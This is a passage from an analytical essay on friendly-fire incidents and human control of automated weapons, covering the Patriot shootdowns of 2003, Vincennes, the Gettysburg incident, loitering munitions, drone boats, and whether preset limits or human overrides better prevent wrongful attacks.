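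The accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire, and the remedy depends on which is right. If Hawley is right, the director needed a display showing that "ready" now meant "fire", much as the drone boats in California needed a clear display of their mode. If Central Command is right, the crews needed a source of information other than a second Patriot battery, which had the same weaknesses as the first.

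An operator could still have aborted the interceptor after launch. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not doing so. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair, because the evidence against the track looked clear only in hindsight. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Why rare errors made up so many of the shots

US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, and two of them, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. With so few engagements, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. The units engaged ten tracks as ballistic missiles, and nine of them were ballistic missiles. They engaged only one as an anti-radiation missile, and it was the Tornado. A commander with this breakdown might reasonably have let crews fire freely at ballistic missiles but required a second check on anything else.

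The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, explained how a system that was usually right could produce such a result. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. The panel estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units in the region had possibly millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. Two mistakes in a million observations would be excellent for any classifier, but with only nine enemy missiles engaged, two mistakes meant that nearly one shot in five was wrong.

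The panel judged the missile defence a substantial success. At least eight of the nine engagements with enemy missiles succeeded, and the ninth probably did. The panel criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation as suited to heavy missile attacks but not to skies full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, fixing the unreliable IFF system and creating safe corridors for returning aircraft. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that an Army briefing had already advised running Patriot manually and setting aside safe areas.

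After the second shooting, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, went further and barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. That protected friendly aircraft, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can grant permission. No more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested against one.

### Training crews to doubt the system

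Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom". Hawley's team spent much of 2004 reading the inquiry reports, interviewing staff and watching crews train. They traced the shootings to decisions made long before the war. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the operators' training did not include this information. Units also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts and trained them through rote drills.

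More operator control alone would therefore not have been enough. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, because the crew will accept its recommendations. He wants training built on difficult and confusing cases, in which operators learn when to question a classification.

The Army then tried new software and a new command post designed to give crews a better picture of the air battle. Crews trained in 2005 and 2006, but in the test that followed, simulated friendly-fire incidents like those in Iraq were still too frequent. The crews had completed their training events without reaching the required level of performance, so the test could not fairly judge the new equipment. By 2017 the Army had added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses, but according to Hawley it had not made training substantially longer.

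Hawley's explanation is more credible than hindsight alone would make it, because he warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, 11 years before the shootings, and the same errors returned in later tests. However, the warning also gave him a stake in the explanation, and an investigator who works backwards from two accidents can almost always find some weakness to blame. His diagnosis identifies the kind of error to expect, but he accepts that his field is very weak at predicting when such errors will happen or how many there will be.

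### USS Vincennes and a working system

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The captain, William Rogers, decided to fire. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner but did not identify it, and was not designed to identify aircraft types. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crowe concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and collected accurate data.

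The crew misread that data. Soon after the airliner took off, an operator detected a military IFF signal and reported an Iranian F-14 fighter. The signal probably came from an aircraft on the ground, because the operator's equipment did not follow the airliner automatically and was still pointed at the airfield. One officer suggested the contact might be a commercial flight. A sailor checked the airline timetable but missed the flight, partly because the room was dark and the flight was 27 minutes late.

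The crew then reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship when it was climbing. Cox (2018) gives a likely reason in *The Fog of War*. Rogers asked about the contact by its track number, 4474, but the computer had given the airliner another number and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending. The answer he received correctly described the jet, not the airliner. Aegis worked as designed, but its design helped to mislead the crew. Crowe recommended that the main display show whether a contact was climbing or descending.

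Crowe thought the altitude error was probably not decisive. Rogers was fighting Iranian gunboats and had less than five minutes to assess the aircraft, which had not answered repeated warnings. The first false report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. Cox notes that the crew sent its warnings on distress frequencies, not on the air traffic control frequencies the pilot was using. He also reports that other captains in the area had correctly judged the aircraft to be an airliner.

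One of them was David Carlson of the frigate Sides, whose radar showed the aircraft climbing steadily. His ship provided the kind of independent check that the Patriot crews lacked, but Carlson did not pass the information on. He assumed that Vincennes had a better picture from its more advanced radar system, which he could not see.

### USS Gettysburg, 36 years later

In December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg fired at two US Navy Super Hornets returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The cruiser's first missile destroyed one jet after the jet's crew had ejected. The second missile's motor burned out, and it missed the other jet by one or two plane lengths.

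The ship's IFF was faulty, and the sailors on watch didn't know it, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. They believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that somebody then called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the strike group's watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The ship launched its two missiles about a minute apart. An order within seconds of the first report might have stopped the second missile but would probably have been too late to save the first jet.

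The investigation judged the captain's decision wrong given the information available to the ship as a whole. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), also lists too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup" (sailors speaking up firmly when a superior is making a mistake) as causes. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group whose aircraft it was protecting.

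A pilot can make the same mistake. Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15Es on 2 March 2026, during the US war with Iran, and all six crew members survived. Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defences. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites unnamed sources who said at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible, which would mean a human in the loop chose to fire on an ally.

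### Jamming and the last stage of an attack

The crews of Vincennes and Gettysburg were on board with their weapons, but the operator of an attack drone depends on a radio link, which an enemy can jam most easily near the target. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance. Suppose an operator transmits from 10 kilometres away and a jammer of equal power stands beside the target. Halfway to the target, the drone receives both signals at equal strength. At 500 metres from the target, the jammer's signal is about 360 times stronger. Hills and buildings may also block the operator's signal as the drone descends.

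Designers have responded by giving software control of the last stage of flight. The operator selects a target on the video, and the drone then tracks it and steers towards it even if the link is lost. According to Just Security, people mostly flew earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, by hand until the final dive. Horowitz cites the war in Ukraine as evidence that forces need such weapons, because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones.

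A drone that needs continuous steering will probably miss if it loses contact, although it may still crash into somebody, whereas a drone with terminal autonomy continues the attack. If it loses contact 500 metres from the target while flying at 25 metres a second, nobody can call it off during the last 20 seconds, even if an ambulance pulls up beside the target. The software could break off the attack if the target no longer matched its stored picture, but a truck would still match if its driver tried to surrender.

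The loss of control is modest in a 20-second dive, since an artillery shell can't be called back either. The loss is greater in a longer autonomous approach. An explosive boat that loses its link 20 kilometres from a harbour and continues at 40 knots runs for about 16 minutes without an operator.

### Kargu-2 and V2U

It is disputed whether any drone has gone further and selected its own human targets in combat. The best-known candidate is the Kargu-2, a small drone made by the Turkish company STM. According to Just Security, a 2021 UN report described its use in Libya to find supply convoys and retreating fighters and attack them without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous. STM disputes this and says an operator is meant to carry out all of a precision strike.

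The missing data link does not show whether the drone chose its own target. An operator could have chosen a convoy before the drone lost contact, as with a Switchblade, or the drone could have searched for targets by itself. STM's statement is also inconclusive, because a manufacturer can describe how a weapon should be used but may not know how a force in Libya used it. The drone's mission settings and video would be much better evidence.

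The claim that Russia's V2U drone can select and attack targets on its own comes from Ukrainian intelligence. Ukraine has good opportunities to examine Russian drones, but it also has an interest in how the world sees them. Examining even a complete drone could show only what its software can do, not whether a person chose the target in a particular attack.

Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy radars without an operator since the early 1990s. Its designers limited it to this one kind of target, which is easier for a machine to recognise than a retreating fighter.

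### Armed boats adrift and drone boats at war

When an explosive boat loses its link and never reaches its target, that is a failure of recovery. In December 2025, Romania's defence ministry announced that its navy had destroyed a drifting Sea Baby, a Ukrainian type of attack boat, because it endangered shipping in the Black Sea. A stopped boat full of explosives poses nearly the same danger as a drifting mine, including to fishermen who may find it.

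The Hague Convention of 1907 requires an unanchored contact mine to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. A navy could apply the same rule to attack boats, with a timer that disarms the warhead after a long loss of contact. The timer would have to work without the boat's main computer. The enemy might capture the disarmed boat intact, which would be a military loss, but a less serious one than sinking a neutral ship.

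The US Navy used drone boats in combat for the first time in July 2026, against Iranian targets. Altman (2026), in *Navy’s Top Admiral Says Getting Drone Boats To The Fight*, reports that drone boats also rescued the crew of an Apache helicopter that Iran shot down near the Strait of Hormuz in June, and later the pilot of a crashed F-16. One naval unit, Task Force 59, ran all these operations. The boat that picked up the F-16 pilot was a Saronic Corsair, probably the same type as the one that stalled and was struck off California in 2025.

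The rescues show that these boats can do useful work in a war zone without putting another crew at risk. Altman does not say who steered the boats or who approved the July attacks, so we can learn little about human control from these operations. An operator may well have steered the last few metres to the survivors by hand, since a misjudged approach can injure them.

Recovering the boats is becoming harder in that region. In 2022, the Navy sent a helicopter from Bahrain when Iran tried to tow away a Saildrone. By September 2026, Iranian attacks had made the Navy's facilities in Bahrain unusable, according to Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy. Caudle also said rough seas were causing problems for the boats. In a major war, fewer nearby ships and bases will be available to recover boats that fail.

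### Override or limits set in advance

Some argue that every weapon should have a human override because it is the last protection against a wrongful attack. The Defense Science Board leaned this way when it asked for more operator control of Patriot. Horowitz argues instead that the judgement that matters comes before launch, when a commander sets limits on place, time and target.

As a rough comparison, the table lists for each shooting an override that people could have used and a limit that somebody could have set beforehand.

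| Case | Possible override | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Wait for the track to change | A missile description based on Iraq's weapons, and return routes that avoided Patriot batteries |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Abort the interceptor | No automatic mode while few missiles were arriving |
| Flight 655, 1988 | Question the report of a descent | No firing into civil air corridors without stronger evidence |
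| Gettysburg, 2024 | Cease fire after the first report | A protected return route for the carrier's aircraft |

In every case, people had an override and did not use it in time. They had no reason to doubt what they believed, and a better override would not have changed that. The limits would have worked even if nobody noticed a mistake, which strongly supports Horowitz's position when a crew has only seconds to act. During an attack that involves jamming, limits may be the only protection left.

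However, limits on firing can put a ship at risk. Crowe noted that air corridors covered more than half of the Gulf, and that an attacker might choose to fly in one. A ban on firing into them would have left a ship exposed over most of its patrol area. Limits also depend on what planners know in advance. Hours before Gettysburg fired, commanders changed the jets' task from striking targets to defending the fleet, so a route set that morning might no longer have matched where they flew.

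Preset limits and human overrides also support each other. A return corridor leaves a crew with fewer doubtful contacts to judge and more time for each. An override covers what the planners did not foresee, such as an airliner that takes off late. A navy that had to choose where to spend first should probably start with limits for weapons that act within seconds and an override for boats on long patrols. But the evidence for these priorities comes from only four shootings, all of them cases in which protection had already failed.

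### What combat records leave out

Much of the evidence is secret. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified, and the Navy removed many of the conclusions from the public version of the Gettysburg investigation. Redactions tend to cover how the equipment failed and who was blamed, which are the details another navy would most need.

Governments at war also have reasons to shape what they publish. In 1988, Crowe told reporters that Vincennes had been in international waters, which he later admitted was wrong. Iran still regards the shooting as deliberate. In November 2026, Ukrainian drone boats attacked Russian ships in and near the Libyan port of Benghazi. Altman reports that the boats supposedly came from a mother ship, while Russia insists that they started from Albania, which Albania denies. If outsiders can't establish where a boat left from, they are unlikely to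 learn whether its operator could have called it back.

Combat is also uncontrolled, so nobody can repeat the Tornado shootdown with a better-trained crew. Several things changed at once after each shooting, including the rules, the software and the threat. If friendly fire then stopped, any of these changes could have been the reason, or there may have been no targets left.

As with accident reports, the largest gap in these cases is how often crews correctly overrode a system. Houthi forces had tried to attack US Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times before Gettysburg fired, and crews must often have held their fire on a contact that turned out to be friendly. Gettysburg's crew targeted a third Super Hornet that night and did not shoot, but this became known only because they had already shot down another.
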